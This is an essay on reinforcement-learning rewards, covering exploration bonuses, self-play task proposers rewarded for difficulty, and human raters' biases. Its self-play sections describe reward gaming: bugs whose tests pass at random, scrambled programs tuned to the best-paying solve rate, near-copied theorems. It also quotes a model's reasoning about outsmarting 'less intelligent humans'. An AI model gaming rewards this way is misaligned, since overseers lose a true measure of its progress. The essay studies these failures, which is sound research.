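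*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes this fading as a serious drawback of random network distillation, because the bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. Some engineers avoid it by resetting the visit counts in every episode, but then the bonus never runs out. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, work out when this makes an agent delay reaching its goal. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth one point, future rewards lose 1 percent of their value per step, and the nth visit to a square in an episode earns 0.1/n. Waiting one step lowers the value of the goal by 0.01, so the agent gains by waiting until the bonus for another visit falls to 0.01, on the tenth visit. It would wait beside the goal in every episode, however long it trained.

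Human curiosity about a particular question usually ends with the answer. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, give the example of a reader who finishes a novel and doesn't want to reread it, but goes straight back to the bookshop for another. They built a simple agent that is only briefly interested in each target but learns a longer-lasting preference for the places where curiosity arises. So a bonus that fades for each thing can still leave an agent with a preference for places where new things keep appearing.

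### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The classic result on reward shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The engineer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount per step. Suppose there is no discount, having a hand in the jar has a potential of 3, and every other state has a potential of 0. The arm then gains 3 points by reaching in and loses 3 by pulling out. These cancel whether or not it comes out with a ball, so the tray remains the better choice. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change preserves the best behaviour in every environment.

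Forbes and colleagues recount some well-known failures of rewards that lack this form. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards its goal rode in small circles. With a potential-based reward, the bicycle would have lost on one half of each circle what it had gained on the other.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential-based shaping reward learns exactly as if it had started with different value estimates and received no extra reward. The potential therefore works like the optimism that a fixed aspiration level produces, and gives the agent no lasting preference.

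Visit counts and prediction errors do not fit the formula, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues adapted them by letting the agent collect bonuses during an episode and taking them back at the end. This worked in small grid worlds, but in their later study, agents trained this way never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge. Because of discounting, the final penalty has to be larger than the early bonuses it cancels. With a discount of 0.99 per step, cancelling a bonus from 1,000 steps earlier requires a penalty about 23,000 times as large.

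They also tried shrinking the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good at first, fell sharply as the bonus approached zero, and never recovered. The points were still available, but the behaviour that had earned them apparently depended on the bonus. This is some evidence against the idea that behaviour learned from a bonus readily lasts after the bonus is gone, at least while the agent is still learning. But the researchers measured scores, not whether the agents still sought out rare states.

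Their own method changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are worth taking. If an action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour by task reward alone, the method cuts the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good, the method keeps the bonus from counting against it. For the arm, this would stop any bonus from making the jar look better than the tray. A version that introduced the correction gradually beat the plain bonus over 20 runs, by a margin that chance would produce about 4 percent of the time. The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of both rewards, and the experiments covered only one game.

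### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the bonus by giving agents a higher reward the more probable their current state was, according to a model of what they had already seen in the episode. In a calm world, such an agent could sit still. But in Tetris, where blocks keep falling, the agents learned to clear rows, because a low, tidy board stays familiar while a growing pile keeps producing new arrangements. In a shooting game, they learned to avoid fireballs.

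An agent rewarded for reaching the most ordinary states it can find can still learn to do something hard, such as keeping a Tetris board tidy, which takes considerable skill. Skilled behaviour alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent values goals partly because they are hard to achieve.

### Novelty search

In reinforcement learning, an exploration bonus usually supplements the task reward. In novelty search, a program instead breeds a population of agents and selects them only for being different. The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers that summarize what an agent did. For a robot in a maze, these might be the coordinates where it stopped. The program saves some of the descriptors in an archive. An agent's novelty score is the average distance from its descriptor to its nearest neighbours, often the closest 15, in the archive and the current population. The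 program makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring agents and repeats the process.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this on mazes with dead ends close to the goal. They compared novelty search with a search that selected the robots that stopped nearest to the goal. In the harder maze, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, while the search for closeness did so in only 3. Robots selected for closeness got stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search stops favouring a dead end once enough robots have stopped there, and selects robots that go somewhere else.

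In this experiment, novel places were harder to reach because robots soon filled the easy ones. This also depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, robots could be novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search rarely solved the maze.

The search favours novelty here, but the robots it produces need not value novelty themselves. Each robot is a fixed network that turns sensor readings into movements. Its inputs don't include the archive or its own score, and every run from the same starting point under the same conditions ends in the same place. Its behaviour was novel only in comparison with that of other robots.

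Whether an agent trained with an exploration bonus seeks novelty itself depends partly on its memory, as in the two-lever example. With its weights frozen, a policy that sees only the current screen will keep going wherever the bonus was last high. A policy with memory could learn to go where it has not yet been in the current episode, especially if the visit counts reset each episode, and so still seek new places after training.

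Later work, known as quality-diversity methods, combines novelty with performance. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, the designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, and the program keeps the best agent it has found for each cell. An unusual gait competes only with similar gaits, so a faster but ordinary one cannot displace it. Cully and colleagues (2015) used the method to prepare thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot. After damage to a leg, the robot could find a gait that worked in about two minutes. The method favours a varied collection, but it gives an agent no extra credit for filling a cell that was hard to fill.

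### Rare answers from language models

Training a language model on its successes can make its answers less varied. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs that a computer could check. After ordinary GRPO training, the model was more likely to prove a theorem within 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts per theorem, it proved fewer theorems than before.

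To find out why, they ranked the attempts at each theorem by their probability under the original model. GRPO was more likely to raise the probability of correct proofs that were already common, and almost never raised that of the rarest ones. GRPO does give a large advantage to a rare success on a hard question, but all correct proofs of the same theorem get the same advantage, and a proof can be rare even when the theorem is easy, if the model usually proves it another way. He and colleagues suspect that the bias against rare proofs comes from how the optimizer adjusts the network, since GRPO's objective includes no such bias.

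Their remedy is to reward common proofs slightly less. In a group of 32 attempts, a correct proof gets a reward of 1 if it is the least probable and about 0.76 if it is the most probable. Wrong proofs get nothing, however unusual they are. The method also skips any theorem on which all the attempts succeed or all fail, so the bonus never applies to a theorem that the model always proves.

The model's attempts during training proved this many of the 9,600 theorems:

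| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch of attempts | 8,008 |
| Rarity bonus | 8,023 |
| Rarity bonus and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The rarity bonus helped, but updating twice on each batch helped almost as much, and adding the bonus to that gained only another 57 theorems. The last three runs also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, though He and colleagues found that this made little difference by itself. The bonus slightly lowered the chance of success in one or two attempts. Because the researchers choose the theorems, the bonus rewards an uncommon route to a proof rather than the choice of a hard theorem.

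Engineers have also adapted curiosity bonuses to language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for answers to which it assigns low probability and for situations where several estimates of its expected reward disagree. They report a gain of about 3 points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The training method can also cancel a bonus. Several recent methods give an answer extra reward for being unlike the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO cancels much of this bonus. Suppose a model gives two equally good answers to a question. If they differ, both get the bonus, so the group average rises by the same amount and neither answer has an advantage. Neither has an advantage if they are identical, so in groups of two GRPO does not favour variety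 over repetition. GRPO keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight, but the share never reaches a half, however large the group.

Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, using a reward meant to make the model's answers match the spread of human opinion. With two answers per question, GRPO pushed the model towards the majority view, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, which credits each answer for what it adds to the group, reduced the error to 0.08.

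The corrected method makes a model vary its answers without making rare answers better in themselves. Suppose a question has four possible answers worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 points, and an answer also earns up to one point for differing from the others in its group. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the model should end up giving them about 54, 29, 14 and 4 percent of the time. The model still sometimes gives the worthless answer because its rarity earns it a bonus, but if the model gave it more often, the bonus would shrink and training would make the answer less frequent again.

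## Rewards for setting tasks that are hard to solve

In self-play, engineers sometimes reward difficulty on purpose, whereas an exploration bonus can do so unintentionally. A proposer sets tasks for a solver and gets more reward the less often the solver succeeds, as long as the solver succeeds sometimes. The engineers want tasks that stay challenging as the solver improves, without having to write them themselves.

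Researchers rewarded agents for setting hard tasks before they applied the idea to language models. In the asymmetric self-play of Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2017), one agent does something in a simulated world and a second agent has to repeat or undo it. The first agent gets more reward the longer the second takes relative to the first agent's own time, so it does best by setting tasks it can do quickly but the second agent can't. In AMIGo (Campero and colleagues, 2020), a teacher network chooses goals for a student. The teacher is rewarded if the student takes at least a certain number of steps to reach the goal, and penalized if the student gets there sooner or not at all. This minimum rises as the student improves.

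### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models and short Python programs. A single model both sets and solves the tasks, with a different prompt for each role. Every task involves a program, an input and an output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

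In each round, the model usually sees six of its earlier tasks and writes a new one that should differ from them. A Python interpreter runs the new program to check that it works, avoids forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. The model then attempts the task eight times, and the fraction of right answers is the solve rate, s. The proposer's reward is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

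If two of the eight attempts succeed, the proposer gets 0.75. If all eight fail, the proposer gets 0, because the solver learns little from a task it never solves. The solver gets 1 for a right answer and -0.5 for a wrong one. Training then updates the model on both roles, comparing each reward with the average for the same role and type of task.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, raising its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, although it had practised only on programs. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 questions from human-curated collections, averaged 48.6 percent. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that models trained this way beat the original models when given a few attempts at a problem, but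 not when given many. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already sometimes solve.

### The success rate that pays best

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's true success probability, p, and this affects which tasks earn the most. The calculation that follows is not one of Zhao and colleagues' results. With n attempts, 1 − s averages 1 − p. When every attempt succeeds, 1 − s is already zero, so the only reward that the rule takes away is the full point the proposer would get when every attempt fails. That happens with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected reward is

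(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

and it is highest when 1 − p = n^(−1/(n−1)).

| Solver's chance of success (p) | Expected reward, 2 attempts | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With eight attempts, the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about 26 percent of the time. With 64 attempts, the best rate is about 6 percent, because a very hard task is much less likely to look impossible. An engineer who adds attempts to measure difficulty more accurately also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks. With two attempts, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is Atkinson's motivation curve. As the number of attempts grows, it approaches 1 − p, Atkinson's value of success.

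Suppose the solver is the robot arm and the proposer chooses the container. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.47 for choosing the jar and 0.10 for choosing the tray. It would therefore choose the jar, even though the arm would choose the tray if the decision were its own.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted the rule to software bugs. Their proposer plants a bug in a real codebase and their solver tries to repair it. If the bug passes validity checks, the proposer gets 1 − 1.8s when s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 when s is 0 or 1. This equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the best success rate is the same. Wei and colleagues, who also use eight attempts, put that rate at around 0.2.

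### What the reward changes

The tasks get harder during training. Chae and colleagues collected 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and had models attempt each one eight times. The models solved the later tasks less often and gave longer answers to them. Zhao and colleagues also found that the proposed programs became more complex and more varied.

But a proposer aiming for a constant success rate would also have to set harder tasks as the solver improved, so the trend does not mean that the proposer was seeking increasing difficulty. The prompts could also have caused the trend. They include a request for a program that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" and list difficulty among the criteria for a good task, so a model that got better at following instructions would also write harder tasks.

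Several comparisons suggest that the difficulty reward contributes little to the solver's progress. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model only as a solver, while still using it to write the tasks, its average score was 45.4 percent, compared with 46.8 percent when they trained both roles. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated this comparison with a different model. Training both roles gave a higher score in coding (56.9 against 55.0 percent) but not in mathematics (47.7 against 48.0 percent). The solver-only version had only one run.

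Wei and colleagues replaced their difficulty reward with a fixed reward for any valid bug and found almost no difference. They suspect that one noisy number per bug is too little information for a proposer to learn what makes bugs hard. Chae and colleagues changed the target so that a solve rate of one half earned the highest reward, and final accuracy fell by 2 percent. If the reward has such a weak effect on what the proposer does, it is less likely to leave the model with a strong preference for difficulty.

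### Hard tasks that teach nothing

A proposer can also reach the ideal success rate with useless tasks. Wei and colleagues describe a bug whose test passes at random with a fixed probability, whatever the solver does. By the formula above, a proposer that set this probability to 0.26 would keep receiving a reward of 0.65 per task even though the solver learned nothing.

Simple precautions may not be enough. If the engineers require tests to give the same result every time, the proposer can make the result depend on a scrambled version of the solver's code, which differs from one attempt to the next. If they forbid changes to the tests, the proposer can hide a random failure in the program and make the codebase too confusing for the solver to find the failure. Something similar could happen in Absolute Zero. The proposer could write a program that scrambles its input in a way the solver can't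 follow, then returns one of four letters. A solver that guessed at random would be right 25 percent of the time, almost exactly the success rate that gives the proposer the highest reward.

Wei and colleagues also describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer, which finds one way of adjusting difficulty and uses only that. It might set long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improves. Or it might chain together tasks like those the solver can already do. If the solver gets each one right 76 percent of the time, it will get five in a row right about 25 percent of the time. Such tasks are hard and might teach the solver something at first, but they would leave out most of what engineers want it to learn.

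These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues doubt that a proposer would find the best of them without some awareness of its own situation. In their experiments, a proposer given a simple prompt instead tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. They got better results by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. They recommend keeping proposers close to real code and limiting how far self-play runs.

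In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) did observe artificial difficulty, in a much longer run than most. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one for practice. The proposer's reward was 1 − s, or zero if the solver never proved the practice theorem or if it was among the easiest 30 percent in the batch.

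When the proposer was rewarded only in this way, it eventually wrote long, convoluted theorems. Over 80 percent of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Judging by solve rates alone, the proposer produced more theorems that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved fewer of the target theorems than it did when the proposer had a better reward.

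Bailey and colleagues' remedy was to add a third role, the Guide, a language model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. They read generated theorems and instructed the Guide to give low scores to theorems with the flaws they found. They then multiplied the proposer's difficulty reward by the Guide's score, and the practice theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the targets. From the trend, they estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the targets with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. The gap is small, and even the version without the Guide did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target theorems.

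The proposer did far worse when the researchers also stopped showing it the unproved targets. It still wrote plenty of theorems that were hard for the solver, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Still, some adjustment of difficulty seems to help. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training the proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote and had little left to practise on.

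In a smaller example from Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by deleting the proposed programs' comments, which sometimes explained what the code did. Performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had worked as hints, letting the solver learn from tasks it couldn't otherwise have solved.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

A more direct remedy is to reward the proposer for how much its tasks help the solver. SOAR, a method from Sundaram and colleagues (2026), trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and measures how much the copy improves on a fixed set of hard problems. That improvement is the reward for the whole group. This method takes a lot of compute. In one reimplementation, each step required 16 separate training runs.

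*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without the extra training. It calculates the direction in which the solver's weights would have to move to make a correct solution to the proposed task more likely. It does the same for a set of reference problems that represent what the engineers want the solver to learn. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two tasks with the same solve rate can therefore earn very different rewards.

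A task still earns such a reward only if the solver succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. But this condition does not favour hard tasks. With eight attempts, a task meets it 57 percent of the time whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. An easy task and an equally useful hard one would have the same chance of a reward.

In a version of Absolute Zero's coding tasks, this reward beat the difficulty reward by an average of 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics benchmarks, over three runs of each. The reference set contained 32 mathematics problems with solutions, so part of the advantage in mathematics may come from information the difficulty reward didn't use.

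The new reward could also be exploited. In a second experiment, with Lean theorems, the proposer wrote variations on a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that theorem served as the reference, so the proposer could easily get a high score by copying the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were close copies, many with only the names changed. Under the difficulty reward, fewer than 1 percent were close copies, because a theorem that the solver can already prove is usually too easy to earn a high reward.

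Multiplying the difficulty reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original theorem almost eliminated the copying. The solver then needed 40 percent less computing time to prove as many theorems as it had with the difficulty reward alone. By the end of training, the total numbers of theorems proved were close, at 2,031 and 2,010, and each method had only one run. Rewarding only different wording worked less well than rewarding only difficulty.

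*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) ties the reward more closely to difficulty. It identifies problems that the solver currently finds moderately hard and uses their structure to set the reward for new ones. This also worked better than a reward based on solve rates. The proposer gains less from making problems bigger or more complicated, because a new problem's solve rate no longer determines the proposer's reward.

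### From the proposer to the solver

The proposer's reward depends partly on how hard a task is for the solver, so the proposer need not value hard tasks that it has to solve itself. Wei and colleagues point out that the two roles have opposing incentives, since the solver gets more reward when tasks are easy.

In Absolute Zero and in Wei and colleagues' system, however, the proposer and solver share weights, so every update to the proposer also changes the solver. Wei and colleagues found that training a model only to plant bugs made it worse at repairing them, so training in one role can affect at least the model's skill in the other. Bailey and colleagues used separate weights, so any tendency to favour convoluted theorems that their proposer learned could affect the solver only through the theorems it was given.

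A model can also learn to behave differently in each role, because the prompt shows which role it is in. Chae and colleagues found that the model's wording stayed less predictable when it was proposing tasks than when it was solving them. A model may learn to make tasks hard when asked to set them, without becoming more inclined to choose hard tasks for itself. A preference learned in one role could still spread to other settings, depending on how the model generalizes.

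None of these studies let the solver choose its tasks, so they cannot show whether it came to prefer hard ones. An experimenter could test this by training one model to solve tasks and set them, with a reward for setting hard ones, a second to do both with a fixed reward for setting any valid task, and a third only to solve tasks. Each model would then take the fixed-payoff test with a prompt that mentions neither role. If the first model preferred hard tasks more strongly than the second, the difficulty reward would be the likely cause. If both preferred them equally, the cause could be practice at writing tasks, or prompts that ask for difficult ones.

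### The "uh-oh moment"

One passage from Absolute Zero might seem to show a model enjoying difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and at step 132 its reasoning before proposing a task described a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" whose output would be extremely hard to work out. The model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment".

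They report "several instances" of worrying reasoning from this model and describe it as occasional, but they give no count or rate and print only this example. Much of the passage repeats the prompt, which describes this kind of task as an I.Q. test for a "test subject" and asks for a program whose output is difficult to predict. The remark about less intelligent humans goes further, but a language model could have picked up that sort of boast from its original training text.

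No evidence links the passage to the difficulty reward. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much reward the task earned, or whether such passages became more common during training. They also do not compare the model with an untrained copy given the same prompt, or with a copy trained only as a solver. If those copies wrote similar passages equally often, the difficulty reward could not explain them.

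## How human raters respond to difficulty

In self-play, a formula sets how much reward a hard task earns. Engineers also train agents on the judgments of human raters, who follow no such formula. If raters gave a success more credit because it was unlikely, they could unintentionally add a difficulty premium to the reward.

### Training a virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner usually behaves (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided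 them. After every step, the worker set a slider that ran from punishment, such as a scolding or a mild electric shock, to praise or treats. The researchers converted the slider's position to a score from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. On the first two walks it behaved as the worker had been led to expect, and on the third it always took the detour. All the workers therefore scored the same first step of the third walk, but with different expectations.

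| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Raters scored the bad dog reliably higher than the other two, whose scores did not reliably differ. Tiredness cannot explain these results, because everyone scored the step at the same point in the session. It might explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on.

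Workers seem to have scored the bad dog higher because it did better than they expected, not because its behavior was improbable. The step was the same for every dog, and it earned praise only from workers who thought the dog was unlikely to avoid the green squares, which looks like a difficulty premium. But the detour was just as unexpected from a good dog, and workers punished that dog for it. The experiment had only one task, so it does not show whether people would rather see a dog attempt something hard.

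### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose the shortest route is worth 3 points, the detour 2, and the walk through the green squares 1. The detour then has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1 for a dog that nearly always walks through the green squares, but about 2 − 3 = −1 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route.

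This would explain why trainers praise a learner less as it improves. Once the dog takes the shortest route every time, taking it again has an advantage of 3 − 3 = 0. It would also explain why trainers teach in stages, praising a clumsy attempt at first and punishing the same attempt once the learner can do better.

The model does not fit all three scores, though. It predicts a score of zero for the dog that had always taken the detour, but that dog got the lowest average. The workers may also have compared each step with the best route, since they had been told to get the dog to the goal as fast as possible. The detour is worse than the best route whatever the dog did before, so it would get a negative score unless it improved on the dog's earlier behavior by enough to outweigh this.

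### COACH

The researchers built the advantage model into a learning algorithm called Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned value function that supplies a prediction error after each action. COACH replaces the critic with a person. Positive feedback makes the agent's recent actions more likely, and negative feedback makes them less likely. Without feedback, the policy stays the same, so a trainer can stop praising a behaviour once the agent has learned it.

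People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH applies their feedback to what the agent was doing slightly earlier. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to agents that see only the raw pixels of the video game Minecraft. These agents learned simple tasks with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback.

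COACH can go wrong if the trainer gives a kind of feedback it isn't designed for. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original version ignores the discount on later rewards. If the trainer reports the reward for each step, the agent may pursue a large, distant reward when a smaller one nearby is worth more after discounting. An observer might mistake this for a preference for demanding goals. Shah and colleagues prove that a modified version learns properly from step-by-step rewards, from advantages, and from feedback that only marks each action right or wrong.

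### When praise becomes a fixed reward

An older method, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train their robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward. One reward was much less than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's prediction for staying still below its prediction for moving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour.

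Treating feedback as a fixed reward could also give an agent a difficulty premium. The following calculation applies this idea to the robot arm and is not one of MacGlashan and colleagues' results. Suppose the arm succeeds nine times in ten at the tray and one time in ten at the jar, and a trainer scores each attempt by how much better or worse it went than expected. An engineer records these scores and uses them as the reward from then on, while the arm practises until it also succeeds nine times in ten at the jar.

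| Goal | Score for a success | Score for a miss | Average before practice | Average after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Jar | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |

The arm now prefers the jar, even though it is equally good at both tasks and the balls are worth the same, because the reward still reflects how hard the jar task used to be. If the trainer had kept watching, the praise for the jar would have shrunk as the arm improved, and the arm would have had no reason to prefer it.

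The problem in this example comes from recording the scores, and an agent that treats live feedback as a reward may avoid the problem. Shah and colleagues simulated a trainer whose feedback always matched the agent's current advantages. In their small grid world, Q-learning, a standard method that treats feedback as a reward, still learned to reach the goal, while TAMER had more difficulty. They have no proof that Q-learning would always succeed.

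### Judging decisions or outcomes

Engineers who train language models usually ask raters to choose between two options instead of scoring one. Most methods that learn from these choices assume that people prefer whichever option collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues argue that people judge by regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For example, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket collects a large reward but may still have made a poor decision.

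For the robot arm, going to the tray has a regret of 0, because it is the best choice. Going to the jar has a regret of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whether or not the arm gets the ball. Neither a rater who judges by regret nor one who looks only at the reward gives extra credit for difficulty. The first would prefer the tray even after a lucky success at the jar, and the second would be indifferent between a success at the jar and a success at the tray.

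Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. People then compared pairs of short clips, and the researchers kept 1,812 judgments from 50 people who had understood the game. In predicting these judgments, the theory that people add up rewards had an error of 0.62 and the regret theory had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Agents trained on small sets of the judgments reached near-perfect play more often if the training assumed regret. With large sets, both assumptions worked.

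The game involved no chance, so the experiment does not show that people ignore luck. The regret theory did better because people also considered where the van started and ended up. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the experimenter asks the question.

Regret compares an action with the best possible behaviour, whereas the advantage in MacGlashan and colleagues' model compares it with the agent's own habits. A rater who judges by regret would therefore give the dog's detour the same score whatever the dog had done before, and the score would remain valid as the dog improved.

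A different problem arises if people judge by regret but the training assumes they add up rewards. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, the program then learns a score that should be 0 for the best action in every situation and negative for the rest. An agent that treats these scores as rewards still behaves as well as possible if the scores are exact. But if the best actions score slightly above or below zero, the error works like the constant bonus or penalty per step described earlier, and the agent may avoid ending the episode or hurry to end it. Treating the scores as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of those fit this explanation.

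### What cancels in a pairwise comparison

Raters of language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict the raters' choices. They commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

chance of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

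Suppose answer A to a hard prompt deserves 2 points and answer B deserves 1. A rater who admires anyone for attempting such a prompt adds 3 points to both.

- Without the premium, the difference is 2 − 1 = 1, and the rater prefers A 73 percent of the time.
- With the premium, the difference is 5 − 4 = 1, and the rater still prefers A 73 percent of the time.

The rater's premium does not affect their choices, so the reward model cannot learn it. The reward model may still give higher scores to answers to hard prompts, because the comparisons do not determine how the scores for one prompt relate to those for another, but the rater's premium would not be the cause.

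If the rater gives the extra 3 points only to A, perhaps because only A is right, the difference becomes 5 − 1 = 4 and the rater prefers A 98 percent of the time. This premium does not cancel out, so training will push the model harder toward right answers on hard prompts. Like GRPO's large advantages for rare successes, this could make the model better at hard problems without making it more likely to choose them.

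If raters scored each answer separately, the reward model would also learn a premium that applies to every answer to a prompt, because it would train on scores of 5 and 4 instead of 2 and 1. GRPO would still remove this premium by subtracting the average reward for the prompt. The premium could affect what the agent learns if the training method compares rewards across prompts, or if the agent can influence which tasks it gets.

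Pairwise comparison offers no such protection when the two options involve different goals. Suppose a rater watches two clips, one of the arm taking a ball from the jar and one of it taking an equally valuable ball from the tray. If the rater adds one point for the harder feat, they will choose the jar 73 percent of the time, and a reward model trained on many such choices would learn to favour the jar. Neither MacGlashan and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues asked people to compare options that differed in difficulty but had the same payoff.

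### Work that seems to have taken effort

Raters rarely know how likely a success was, but they may have some idea of how much work went into it. Kruger and colleagues proposed in *The effort heuristic* (2004) that people use effort as a rule of thumb for quality. This differs from effort justification, in which people value something more because they put effort into it themselves.

In one experiment, people read a poem and learned that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who heard 18 hours rated it more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In another, people compared two paintings. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did.

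A third experiment used pictures of medieval arms and armour. People rated a piece higher if they were told the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it instead of 15, and the difference was larger when the picture was blurred. This suggests they used effort mainly as a clue to quality they could not judge directly. If so, raters may rely on effort more when they cannot check an answer, as with a long proof or unfamiliar code.

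Later results are less consistent. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments with online participants. They reproduced the result for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. Effort may even lower ratings of some kinds of work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, asked undergraduates to rate the creativity of amateur drawings and reported an "effort-derogation effect".

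None of these experiments varied the chance of success, which is separate from effort. A rater who rewards hours of work could therefore teach an agent to look hard-working without teaching it to value hard goals.

### Longer answers

People who rate a language model's answers do not usually learn how much time an answer took to produce, but they can see its length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several studies in which people tended to choose the longer of two answers. It also cites evidence that training can turn a slight preference for length in the ratings into a much larger one in the model.

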